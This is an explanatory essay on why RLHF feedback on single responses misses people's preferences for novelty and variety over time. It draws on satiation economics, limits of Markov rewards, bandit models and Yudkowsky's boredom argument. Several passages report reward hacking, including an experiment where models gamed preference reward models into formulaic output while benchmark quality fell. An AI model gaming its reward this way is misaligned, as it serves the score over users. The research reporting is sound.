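# Preferences for novelty and variety that single-episode feedback cannot capture

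## What feedback on single responses records

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text so far. After its first training, mostly on text from the web, a model tends to continue whatever someone types instead of answering it. Developers turn it into an assistant in a second phase called post-training. Part of this phase is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and pick the ones they like better, and developers adjust the model to produce more responses like those.

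People giving feedback nearly always judge one response to one request. Much of what they want from books, meals, music or conversation is not about single items. Someone can love a song and not want to hear it twice in a row, or enjoy a bestseller and dislike the idea of a country where everybody reads only that. These preferences are about combinations of items, over time for one person or across many people. Whether judgments of single responses can capture them depends on what goes into the judgments and how training uses them.

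### From choices to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic recipe in three steps. Developers first train a model on example exchanges until it follows instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, which rates how good a response is with a single number. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its responses get higher ratings.

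*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) set the pattern. It describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and took most of the prompts from what customers had typed into one of its web pages. The reward model's training set held 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranked four to nine responses to each. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

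A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links these pairs to scores. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses to it, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of a response. The probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so a score of three means nothing by itself. The formula's only inputs are the prompt and the response, so a joke gets the same score on its first telling and its fortieth unless the prompt includes the person's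 history.

In the last step the assistant, written $\pi$, generates responses, and an algorithm changes it to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, to measure how far the assistant has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model it started as. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers need some limit of this kind because the reward model only approximates human judgment. An assistant trained to maximize the score without one will find responses that score well but aren't good, which researchers call reward hacking. The penalty also has some effect on variety, since a model that stopped giving most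 of its earlier answers would have moved a long way. The average score doesn't depend on variety. If an assistant gives the same high-scoring story to a thousand people who ask for one, the average is as high as it would be for a thousand different stories that scored equally well.

Preference training no longer dominates post-training as it did in 2022. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, note that rewards a program can check, such as unit tests for code, are now the standard. They argue that preference models remain valuable for open-ended work such as counselling and creative writing, where no program can check quality. People would also be likely to notice repetition in these uses. AI models now supply some of the comparisons that humans once made, though according to Lambert the leading companies still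 treat human preference data as a competitive asset. Replacing the human judge with an AI does not by itself extend the comparison beyond two responses to one prompt.

### What the rater sees

A rater typically sees a prompt, any earlier turns of the same conversation, and two or more candidate replies. In an early Anthropic interface, which Lambert reproduces, a worker chatted with the model and chose between two possible answers. The worker could mark the strength of the preference on an eight-point scale, but training used only which answer won. Some products collect feedback from their own users, who choose between two answers shown side by side or click thumbs up or thumbs down.

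The screen does not show what the person who wrote the prompt asked for yesterday, or what a thousand other people received for the same request. The InstructGPT contractors were not the users whose prompts they judged, so they had to guess from the text what those users wanted. The team also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and kept no more than 200 from any one user. These steps are sensible for a training set, but they leave fewer cases of a user returning with nearly the same request and hoping for something different, which is one of the few kinds of evidence about sequence the data might have contained.

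In reinforcement learning, an episode is a self-contained run, such as one game of chess, after which everything resets. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the training environment presents a random customer prompt, receives a response, assigns a reward and ends the episode. Lambert describes the standard setup in the same terms and adds that the model's response does not affect which prompt comes next. Someone's hundredth request for a bedtime story therefore starts from the same blank state as the first.

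Raters don't start fresh with each comparison, though. They work through long queues, and Lambert lists among the known weaknesses of the method that preferences may shift as a person labels many examples in a row, while the model treats each label as independent. A rater who has read thirty stories that open with a storm may well choose the one that doesn't, so some fatigue probably does affect the data. But if the stored record contains only a prompt, a winner and a loser, and not what the rater read earlier, the reward model can learn only a mild general penalty for storm openings, which it will apply even for a reader who has never seen one. Ranking several responses together has a similar limit. A contractor can see that eight of nine poems are nearly the same, but can only put the nine in order, not mark the group down for repetition.

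Experiments by Baldo and colleagues show what can happen when an assistant is trained hard against such scores. They trained an open model for 200 steps against a reward model built on psychologists' preferences between counselling replies, and did the same for short stories with a reward model built on readers' preferences. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. The researchers point out that starting a single reply this way does no harm. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

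The counselling reward kept rising while this happened, but scores fell on MindEval, a separate benchmark of whole counselling conversations. The largest drop was on the part that covers repeated phrases and formulaic structure, from 3.29 at the run's best point to 2.52 near its end. This is good evidence that a habit can spread through most of a model's output while the score for individual replies keeps rising, but only weak evidence about how much variety people want, because a language model graded MindEval and the episode is a case of reward hacking.

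### Longer episodes

One remedy is to judge whole conversations. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) treats the usual setup as a one-turn interaction and extends it to many turns, with the rater giving a single preference between two complete conversations. This matters for planning, because a chatbot that asks a clarifying question looks worse than one that answers straight away until the rater sees how much better the eventual answer is. In the paper's tests, where a simulated teacher guided a student through a topic, training on whole conversations clearly beat training on single turns. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) describes a broader move in this direction.

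A judge given the earlier replies could in principle penalise repetition. Baldo and colleagues tried this too. Their model wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each one using the conversation so far. The reward still rose while quality on the benchmark fell, and some of the same habits came back, including asking several questions at once. Access to the history is evidently not enough if the reward model never learned to penalise repetition. The usual data may not teach this, because standard preference datasets mostly contrast only the final turn, according to *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on multi-turn reward models. Similarly, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* that training on live interaction typically reduces a whole exchange to one reward at the end.

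All of this lengthens the episode, but it still normally ends when the conversation does. That limit comes from the comparisons people choose to collect, not from the mathematics. The $x$ in the Bradley–Terry formula could hold a month of someone's earlier conversations, and a rater could compare one month with another.

### Novelty, variety and diversity

"Variety" can mean several things. Sequential variety is difference among the things one person receives over time, while population variety is difference among the things that different people receive or produce. Suppose a music service plays each of its million subscribers one song every morning. If it plays everyone the same song each day and changes the song daily, every listener gets full sequential variety, but there is no population variety. If it instead gives each subscriber a different song and repeats it every day, the population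 hears a million songs, but each listener hears only one and is tired of it within a week.

Output diversity is the spread of responses a model gives when someone samples the same prompt many times. It is a property of the service and can be measured without any listeners. The service with the fixed list has none, because every request for Monday's song returns the same song, yet its subscribers never hear a repeat until the list runs out. A service that draws at random from twenty songs has a fair amount, but each draw ignores the earlier ones, so any one subscriber has about a 70 per cent chance of hearing some song twice within a week. On any morning, about 50,000 people also hear the same track. Measuring output diversity therefore does not show how much variety anyone experiences.

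"Novel" means new to a person or, where stated, to a whole population. A hit song from 1965 is novel to a teenager who has never heard it, even though it isn't new to her country's population.

One reason people want variety is satiation, which Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, defines as the drop in enjoyment that comes with repeated consumption. On this account, enjoyment usually recovers after a break, and how much a person likes something now depends on how much of it they have had, how varied their recent experiences were, and how long ago they last had it. Redden compares a current state of desire to a "snapshot within an ongoing movie". A rating of one response is also a snapshot, and $r(x,y)$ does not include the amount, variety or timing of past experiences. Repetition can also increase liking, as an unfamiliar thing becomes familiar. *The Properties and Antecedents of Hedonic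 Decline* (Galak and Redden, 2018) uses "hedonic decline" as the general term for cases where enjoyment falls.

Lyubomirsky (2011) describes a related idea, hedonic adaptation, as the process by which people get used to something good or bad, so that its emotional effect weakens. Her examples are a new mansion, the loss of a job, and dialysis three times a week. Dialysis is a repeated event, so the concept partly overlaps with satiation. But satiation comes from repeated recent exposure and usually passes after a break, whereas adaptation here means that the emotional effect of a lasting change in circumstances has faded. A change of genre may help a reader who is satiated with detective stories. It is unlikely to restore the wonder of a reader who spent a month marvelling at a machine that writes stories and now takes it for granted.

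### Two questions

Feedback on single responses may miss preferences about sequences. If so, every response in a month of use could be preferred in its own comparison, even though the person would rather have had a different series of responses over the month. Formal examples prove that adding up scores for single responses can rank sequences wrongly, but how often people actually have such preferences is an empirical question.

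Feedback on single responses also misses preferences about what a population receives as a whole. These preferences don't depend on anyone being bored, since each person may hear a song once, like it, and still prefer to live among people who heard other things. Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose story A over story B. The Bradley–Terry formula turns that into a lead of about 0.4 points for A, which accurately reflects how many raters prefer A. It doesn't show whether any of them would want the other 40 per cent to get A as well, because nobody asked them.

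An early rating can also be wrong because advice that looked excellent turns out to be mistaken, but that problem needs a different remedy. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks for a rating just after a conversation with an AI model and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation for a trip the user had discussed. Over two weeks, eight participants produced 182 conversations and 71 follow-ups. When participants revised their trust in an answer, they mostly lowered it, and they attributed the change more to checking sources and revisiting their options than to the passage of time. The result is exploratory because there were so few participants, but the mechanism is fairly clear. They had learned something about that one response, and a rater who knew it on the first day could have given the later rating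 immediately. With the fortieth joke, the rater may have nothing more to learn about the joke itself, but a rating of that joke alone doesn't take the other thirty-nine into account.

Slow harm to the user is a separate problem. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that training on momentary satisfaction can reward behaviour that weakens skills, relationships and people's control over their own lives. These harms build up over many exchanges, as boredom does, and single ratings may miss them for similar reasons. They also include the growing sameness of creative ideas, which falls under the question about populations. Loss of skill falls under neither question, because a student who receives a different and delightful essay every day can still forget how to write.

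## When the value of a sequence is not the sum of its parts

Developers who train an assistant to raise its average score treat one person's thirty requests for a story as thirty unrelated requests. The value of the month is then the sum of thirty separate scores. This assumption is additive separability: the value of a sequence is the sum of the values of its items, and each item has the same value regardless of the others. For responses $y_1,\dots,y_T$,

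$$V(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(y_t).$$

If this holds, the order of the items makes no difference.

### Two stories over four nights

Suppose Ruth asks an assistant for a bedtime story on four nights, and the assistant can tell either a detective story (A) or a ghost story (B). A is worth 10 points to her and B is worth 8, but either one loses 4 points if she heard the same kind the night before. Four detective stories are then worth 10 + 6 + 6 + 6 = 28, and four ghost stories are worth 8 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 20. Alternating them, ABAB, gives 10 + 8 + 10 + 8 = 36.

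Raters who compare the two stories without having heard others beforehand, and who pick the better one, always choose A. If their choices are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they choose A 88 per cent of the time. Either way A gets the higher score, so an assistant that maximizes the score tells Ruth a detective story every night, which gives her 28 points when she could have had 36.

No fixed scores for A and B can rank ABAB above both AAAA and BBBB, however many ratings we collect. If the scores are $a$ and $b$, the totals for AAAA, BBBB and ABAB are $4a$, $4b$ and $2a+2b$. Alternation beats four detective stories only if $2a+2b>4a$, which means $b>a$, and it beats four ghost stories only if $2a+2b>4b$, which means $a>b$, so it can't beat both. Its total is always the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both.

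Giving later nights less weight leads to the same contradiction, because the weights are all positive. If each story can have a different score on each night, ABAB can come first, but only if A scores higher on the first and third nights and B on the second and fourth. BABA then comes last of the sixteen possible series, although Ruth also values it at 36.

Now take Sam, who never tires of anything. A is always worth 10 to him and B is always worth 8. The totals look like this:

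| Series | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| AAAA | 28 | 40 |
| BBBB | 20 | 32 |
| ABAB | 36 | 36 |
| A coin toss each night (average) | 30 | 36 |

Ruth and Sam choose between the two stories in the same way when both stories are fresh. A developer therefore can't tell them apart from these choices, however many there are and however they are analysed, even though Ruth would do best with alternation and Sam with a detective story every night. Making the assistant alternate for everyone wouldn't fix the problem, because Sam would lose 4 of his 40 points.

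The coin toss is there because developers can easily make a model's output more random. If the assistant picks each night's story by a fair toss, the stories are worth 9 on average, or 36 over four nights. But the toss does not depend on the previous night's story, so each of the last three nights has an even chance of being a repeat, which takes 4 points off Ruth's total. Her average total is therefore 30, which recovers only 2 of the 8 points she lost. The best fixed odds for her are two to one in favour of A, which still average only 30.7. One in eight series of fair tosses alternates all the way through, and another one in eight gives her the same kind of story every night.

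### How economists added history

Economics has relied on additive separability since 1937, when Paul Samuelson proposed the discounted-utility model in an article of five pages. The model adds up a person's enjoyment in each period and gives later periods less weight:

$$U=\sum_{k=0}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^{k}u(c_k),$$

where $c_k$ is what the person consumes in period $k$ and $\rho$ is the rate at which the weight falls. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, separate two assumptions within it. Under consumption independence, enjoyment in one period does not depend on consumption in any other, so a choice between Italian and Thai food tonight shouldn't depend on whether the diner had Italian last night. Under utility independence, only the discounted sum of enjoyment matters, which rules out preferring a steady month to a turbulent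 one with the same sum.

Ruth's preferences violate consumption independence but satisfy utility independence. The values of her four nights can still be added up, as long as each night's value accounts for the night before. The preferences of a reader who wants a month of stories to build towards a climax also violate utility independence, and a better measure of boredom would not be enough to represent them.

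Samuelson doubted the independence assumption. As Frederick and colleagues recount, he wrote in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday could be expected to affect how he weighed wine against milk today. Tjalling Koopmans, who derived the model from axioms in 1960, also did not claim that the assumption was very realistic. The model spread anyway, largely because it was simple.

Marketing researchers had a practical reason to drop the assumption, since people kept switching brands even when prices and availability hadn't changed. Some treated the switching as random. McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, argued that much of it follows from what a person has recently consumed. In her model, each soft drink adds to a person's stock of attributes such as sweetness and carbonation, and the stocks run down over time. In her simplified illustration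 a Coke adds nine units of caffeine and half the stock disappears each day, so a Coke on Monday and another on Tuesday leave a stock of 13.5. The satisfaction that a drink gives through attribute $j$ is

$$-w_j\,(I_j+x_j-x_j^{*})^2,$$

where $I_j$ is the current stock, $x_j$ is the amount in the drink, $x_j^{*}$ is the person's ideal stock and $w_j$ is the importance of the attribute. A sweet drink appeals when the stock of sweetness is low and puts the same person off when it is high.

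McAlister tested the model on 36 business students, who ranked ten soft drinks about twice a week and reported what they had drunk. She fitted it to the first 50 days, and it predicted choices over the last 30 better than two versions of a model that treated every choice as independent. The group was small, and the students said that price, taste and other things also affected what they drank. But the model predicted better despite using a guess for how fast the stocks run down, one half for every attribute and every student.

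In McAlister's model, people tire of attributes as well as items, so drinking a Pepsi makes a Coke less appealing. A language model seldom repeats a story word for word, but a reader can still tire of storms, wise old lighthouse keepers or a certain rhythm. McAlister also showed that an analyst who ignores the stocks gets the importance weights right but underestimates the ideal for each attribute by exactly the amount in stock when the person answered. Someone who has just had three sweet drinks would seem to dislike sweetness. Ratings from people who are tired of an attribute could bias a reward model in the same way.

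Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Satiation in Discounted Utility*, changed Samuelson's model itself. Let $y_t$ be the satiation left over from earlier consumption and $x_t$ the amount consumed now. The enjoyment in period $t$ is

$$v(y_t+x_t)-v(y_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=\gamma\,(y_t+x_t),$$

where $v$ is a curve that flattens as it rises and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the share of satiation that lasts into the next period. Each helping counts only for what it adds to the satiation already there. With $v(x)=\sqrt{x}$ and $\gamma=0.5$, a first helping of one unit is worth 1, and a second in the next period is worth about 0.52. After a gap of one period the second helping is worth 0.62, and after two periods 0.71. If $\gamma$ is zero, nothing carries over and the model turns back into Samuelson's. The same happens when the gaps between occasions are long.

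### What a reward can express

Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied the problem in a more general form. They usually model an agent that moves through a series of states and takes an action in each one. Its policy is the rule that picks the action, and a reward scores each step. The reward is Markov if it depends only on the current step (the state, the action and sometimes the next state) and not on the path that led there. The reward model in preference training is Markov, with the prompt as the state and the response as the action.

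In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each type, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples closely resembles Ruth's case. There are two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. Suppose a reward makes both of these policies optimal. One takes action 1 in the first state and the other takes action 2 there, so both actions must be equally good in that state. The same is true in the second state. Taking the same action in both states is therefore also optimal, so no reward can make only the two acceptable policies optimal.

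Markov rewards can also fail to capture some preferences for sameness. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent that must always move in the same direction across a grid, where any of the four directions will do. If the state records only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes exactly those four policies the best. A reader who doesn't mind who narrates a serial, as long as the narrator stays the same, has this kind of preference.

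They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used an algorithm to check how many a Markov reward could express. In nearly all settings, it could not express some of the sets, so the failures aren't confined to specially built cases. Human preferences aren't random, though, so this result doesn't tell us how many of them a Markov reward would fail to express.

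In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study kinds of task that people might actually set. Suppose someone wants both amusement and instruction, and judges a month by whichever they got less of. Whether a joke or a science article is the better choice tonight then depends on how much of each they have already had. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can rank policies by a combination of several rewards only if the combination is a weighted sum. Because the lower of two totals is not a weighted sum, a single Markov reward cannot represent this person's preference.

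They prove a similar result for diminishing returns, where each extra point of total reward matters less to a person than the one before. If each step counts at least half as much as the previous step, no Markov reward can represent this preference over all possible trajectories. Another result concerns tasks that depend on what an agent could have done. For example, a reader may want a ghost story to be available even on nights when she chooses a detective story. A Markov reward can express this preference in any one known environment, but the same reward won't express it in all environments.

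The strength of these results depends on what it means for a reward to express a task. Skalse and Abate point out that if the desired policy only has to come out best, some Markov reward will work for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best policy, so the ranking of imperfect policies matters too. Ruth's assistant fails even the easier test if it starts each night from the same blank state. It can then follow only two policies without randomness, always A or always B, and no reward can teach it to alternate because it cannot know which story it told last.

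### Putting history into the state

That also suggests the repair. If the state includes last night's story, Ruth's values fit in a small table:

| Last night | A tonight | B tonight |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 8 |
| A | 6 | 8 |
| B | 10 | 4 |

The reward is Markov again because the state now includes the relevant part of the past. The entries along ABAB add up to 36, as they should, and the assistant can now follow the policy "tell the kind you didn't tell last night". In general, a reward that depends on history becomes Markov if the state contains the whole history.

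A history-conditioned comparison, in which someone who has just had one response chooses the next, can supply information that fresh ratings leave out. When Ruth chooses the day after a detective story, the ghost story leads by two points, so she picks it 88 per cent of the time. Sam picks it 12 per cent of the time, so the comparison distinguishes two people whose fresh ratings are identical. It also measures how much repetition matters to Ruth. The detective story's lead over the ghost story goes from plus two points to minus two, so repetition lowers its value to her by 4 points.

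That last step assumes that a detective story doesn't change the value of the ghost story that follows it. Ruth's comparisons can't test this because they reveal only differences in value between the options. If every A took three points off whatever came next, her choices after an A would be the same, but ABAB would be worth 30 instead of 36. Asking her to compare whole series would show whether the assumption holds, and a later section covers how developers might collect such answers.

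The harder difficulty is the number of possible sequences. With twenty kinds of story and thirty nights, there are about $10^{39}$, and no one will rate more than a tiny fraction of them. Abel and colleagues cite the growth in the number of sequences as they get longer as one reason to study Markov rewards. Any practical system has to compress the history into a few quantities, as McAlister did with her stocks of attributes, and will miss whatever the compression leaves out.

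Online shops face a simple version of this problem when they keep showing tents to a customer who has just bought a tent. *Learning to Forget* (2026) describes a recommender that predicts how long a customer will take to need a type of product again and turns down the influence of a past purchase for most of that time. The weight on the purchase is

$$m=1-a\,\sigma\!\left(k\left(\alpha-\frac{\Delta t}{c}\right)\right).$$

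Here $\Delta t$ is the time since the purchase, $c$ is the predicted cycle, $a$ is close to 1 when a product belongs to the category just bought, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight changes. With the suggested $\alpha$ of 0.8 and a cycle of 30 days, the weight for products in the same category starts near zero, reaches one half on day 24 and then approaches one. The recommender stores only a time and a category, which is enough for coffee filters but probably not for stories, because stories don't run out.

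### When it pays to plan ahead

A system that knows how tired someone is still has to decide what to offer. The standard model for repeated choices of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several arms and receives a reward. The classic version has fixed odds on each arm. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2021), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, let the reward of an arm fall with use and recover with rest. Leaving out random noise, an arm with satiation level $s_t$ pays

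$$b-\lambda s_t,\qquad s_{t+1}=\gamma\,(s_t+u_t),$$

where $b$ is the reward when fresh, $\lambda$ sets how strongly satiation lowers it, $\gamma$ is the share of satiation that lasts, and $u_t$ is 1 if the player pulls the arm at step $t$ and 0 otherwise.

A song with $b=3$, $\lambda=3$ and $\gamma=0.5$ gives 3 on the first play, 1.5 on the second, 0.75 on the third and less than 0.4 on the fourth if the plays are consecutive. If the listener skips it once after the third play, the next play gives about 1.7, and if they skip it twice, about 2.3. Each consecutive play reduces the value by less than the one before, and each additional skip restores less of it.

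The greedy strategy always plays whichever arm is most enjoyable right now, given the history. Liu and colleagues prove that this is optimal if all the arms have the same $b$, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ and there is no noise. In that case, the greedy player goes through the arms in a fixed cycle, which gives as much variety as possible, and doesn't need to know the three parameters.

When the arms differ, choosing the best next story each night can lead to a worse series. This greedy approach works for Ruth when the repetition loss is 4 points, because after a detective story, the ghost story is worth 8 and another detective story only 6. If the loss were 1.5, a repeated detective story would be worth 8.5, and the greedy assistant would never switch. Over a long run it would earn about 8.5 a night. Alternation would earn 9, because each ghost story lets the next detective story return to its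 full 10. Yet Ruth would choose another detective story each time someone asked her what she wanted next, even with her history fully in mind. A history-conditioned comparison of the next response is therefore not always enough, and someone has to use the answers to compare whole series.

Baucells and Sarin (2007), in *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation*, give an example of choosing between A and B in each of ten periods. In the second period, A is worth 0.42 and B only 0.29. But the next A is worth 0.54 after a B and 0.39 after an A. Choosing the better option in each period gives A ten times and a total of 3.91, which ranks 88th among the 1,024 possible series. The best plan, which includes three Bs, gives 4.16. Strict alternation until the final period gives 4.12, so a rough rule gets most of the benefit. They describe the results of choosing one period at a time as substantially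 inferior, though in this example perfect planning adds only about 6 per cent.

A sequence can be worth far more than the sum of its parts. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 after a rest and almost nothing if the player has just used it, and the other always gives nothing. A greedy player, who always takes the higher immediate reward, never picks the empty arm and so never lets the good arm recover. If "almost nothing" is 0.01, the greedy player earns about 2 points in 100 steps, while alternating between the arms earns 50. The paper notes that earlier work guarantees the greedy player at least half of the best possible total when recovery follows a suitably curved path, with the biggest gains coming first, but this example doesn't meet that condition.

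Finding the best plan is hard. In the rebounding model, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of steps. Laforgue and colleagues prove that optimal planning in their model is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Two simpler approaches can come close to the optimum. One is to plan a limited number of steps ahead, carry out that plan, and then plan again. Liu and colleagues show that if each plan covers about the square root of the total number of steps (ten steps for a run of a hundred), the average loss per step compared with the best plan shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The other approach is to repeat a well-chosen cycle. In Laforgue and colleagues' model, with five arms and rewards between 0 and 1, some cycle of 100 steps comes within 0.07 per step of the optimum.

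All of this assumes that the system knows how quickly the person tires. If it doesn't, the algorithm that Liu and colleagues propose estimates this by first pulling each arm repeatedly and measuring how the reward falls. For a music recommender, that means playing a listener the same song repeatedly until they start to get bored with it. The algorithm also needs a series of rewards from one person, which a dataset of fresh comparisons from many raters does not contain.

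### How large the effects would have to be

What an assistant should do depends on the size of the history effect, which the theory doesn't specify. In the long run, Ruth gets 9 points a night from alternation and 10 minus the repetition loss from detective stories alone. If the loss is below 1 point, she is better off with detective stories every night, even though she tires of them a little. Between 1 and 2 points, alternation is better, but an assistant that looks only at the next night won't find it. Above 2 points, such an assistant will alternate as long as it knows last night's story. Fresh comparisons between A and B give the same result in all three cases.

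It is also an open question whether repeated exposure makes people like something more or less. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, Agarwal and Brown (2024) study recommendations for people whose choices depend on a fading memory of past choices, much as in the satiation models. For one important group of their results, they assume that liking generally rises with familiarity, which they describe as a common assumption in the field. Advertising models also differ. *Ads that Stick* (2025) describes an early model in which adverts build up goodwill and cause no annoyance. In that model, it is best to show most of the adverts at the start. The paper's own model includes both a benefit from exposure and satiation from repetition.

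In Baucells and Sarin's model, which combines satiation with habit formation, consumption also raises the level a person is used to, so going without a habitual good hurts. In their example, three equally good options each cause the same satiation. When habits form very slowly, the best plan rotates among all three. When they form somewhat faster, it alternates between two, and when they form faster still, it stays with one. Satiation is equally strong in every case, so evidence that people get bored does not by itself show that they would be better off with more variety.

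The remaining unknown is how long the effects last. McAlister's figure of one half for the retention parameter in her model was a guess. *Satiation and switching* (Sarigöllü, 1998) was apparently the first paper to estimate the parameter, using a method for purchase data. Its value matters a great deal for someone who uses an assistant only occasionally. If half the satiation lasts from one day to the next, less than 1 per cent is left after a week, and a person who asks for a story every Sunday starts almost fresh each time. If nine tenths lasts, nearly half remains the following Sunday.

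## Whether novelty is valued for itself or as a means

Suppose a pill could stop Ruth from tiring of detective stories. Four in a row would then be worth 40 points to her, more than the 36 she gets now from alternating them with ghost stories. If Ruth wants variety only because repetition spoils her enjoyment, she should take the pill and hear a detective story every night. But if she also values variety for its own sake, she would stop complaining after taking the pill but still lack the variety she wants.

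In the satiation models, variety matters only because it increases enjoyment. Some philosophers and writers on AI think people also value novelty as an end, apart from any enjoyment it brings. If they are right, even a perfect record of how much someone enjoyed each response would not capture how much that person values novelty itself.

### The argument from boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about the risks of advanced AI, holds that novelty is an end. In *Value is Fragile* he imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind, he argues, would spend the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience". The argument can be set out like this:

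1. The mind gives an experience the same value however often it has happened before.
2. It looks for better experiences only while the expected improvement is worth the cost of searching.
3. In a long enough future, the search therefore ends early, and the mind repeats the best experience it has found.
4. A future made up of one repeated experience is worth almost nothing by human standards, however good the experience is.
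5. So a mind can have almost every human value and still produce a future that is worth almost nothing.

The opening premise is a form of additive separability. A small calculation shows why the search would end early. Suppose the mind has a million days, and a new kind of experience is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1. Trying one out takes a day that is worth nothing in itself. If the best find so far is worth $q$, another try improves on it by $(1-q)^2/2$ on average, and the mind benefits from the improvement on each of the $n$ days that remain. Searching pays while

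$$n\,\frac{(1-q)^2}{2}>q.$$

With a million days left, this holds until the best find is worth about 0.9986, which takes about 700 days on average. The mind then repeats that experience for the other 999,300 days. With a hundred million days left, it would search for about 7,000, so the share of time it spends searching falls from 0.07 per cent to 0.007 per cent. This result depends on experiences having a maximum value. If they could be better without limit, and much better ones kept turning up often enough, the mind could keep searching for a large part of its time.

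The novelty Yudkowsky values is found in activities that people can still learn from. He doesn't think all repetition is bad, since nobody wants to get bored with breathing, or with changing their mind when the evidence changes. He also doesn't count every difference as novelty. A video game level with one pixel in a new shade is still the same level, and a bedtime story with new names and the old plot probably wouldn't count either.

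He also distinguishes novelty from the feeling of novelty. *Value is Fragile* describes a mind that constantly feels it is making important discoveries but never makes any. He considers that future dull and repetitive too, although the mind would never notice.

### Would any capable agent get bored?

Several of Yudkowsky's readers objected that boredom evolved because it is useful. An agent that keeps doing the same thing will miss better options, so any agent capable of science or engineering should explore even if no one gives it a taste for novelty. One example was a gold-mining machine, which would keep digging indefinitely but would drop a line of research that had stopped producing results.

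Yudkowsky anticipates the objection in *Value is Fragile*. He accepts that a capable agent explores, but only as much as is efficient, and then spends most of its time on the best option it has found. Humans may have evolved boredom because exploring helped their ancestors, but they now want new things even when exploring has no further benefit. Similarly, people enjoy sex with contraception, although sexual pleasure evolved because it led to children.

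The critics also replied that the search may never end. If rivals keep inventing things, an agent that stops learning will lose to one that doesn't. One reader suggested that animals that depend on learning, such as parrots, dogs and humans, suffer from boredom, while spiders and sea urchins seem not to.

This is a good reason to expect powerful agents to stay inventive, but it doesn't show that they would want varied experiences. An agent could develop new defences every year and use the resources it protected to repeat the same experience. Similarly, a music service that tries out songs to learn a listener's taste needs less variety as its estimates improve, but a listener who values variety for its own sake will still want it after the service has learned their taste. On this point Yudkowsky's answer succeeds, because usefulness explains why agents explore but not why they should continue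 once they know what is best.

### How much is lost without boredom

The claim that a repetitive future would be worth almost nothing is harder to defend. In the long run, an assistant that ignores Ruth's boredom gives her 6 points a night, while alternating would give her 9. She loses a third of the value, which is a lot but far from all of it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the more general claim that a slightly wrong set of values, pursued with enough power, leads to a worthless future. The closest thing he has found to a formal argument is a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable when people optimize for it. Two sets of values may agree about familiar options but disagree about the extreme ones that a very powerful agent could reach. The best option by one set may then be no better than a random option by the other. Carlsmith doesn't think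 this settles the matter, because it leaves unexplained when and why the two sets stop agreeing. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of small difference. Removing boredom altogether, for example, is not much like getting its strength slightly wrong.

Carlsmith also objects that some of his friends would be happy with a future that repeats the best experiences, though he admits that his social circle is unusual. By Yudkowsky's standard, their values would ruin the future almost as thoroughly as those of an AI that turned everything into paperclips. Carlsmith says the idea that they would change their minds after more thought is a convenient empirical assumption that nobody has yet defended.

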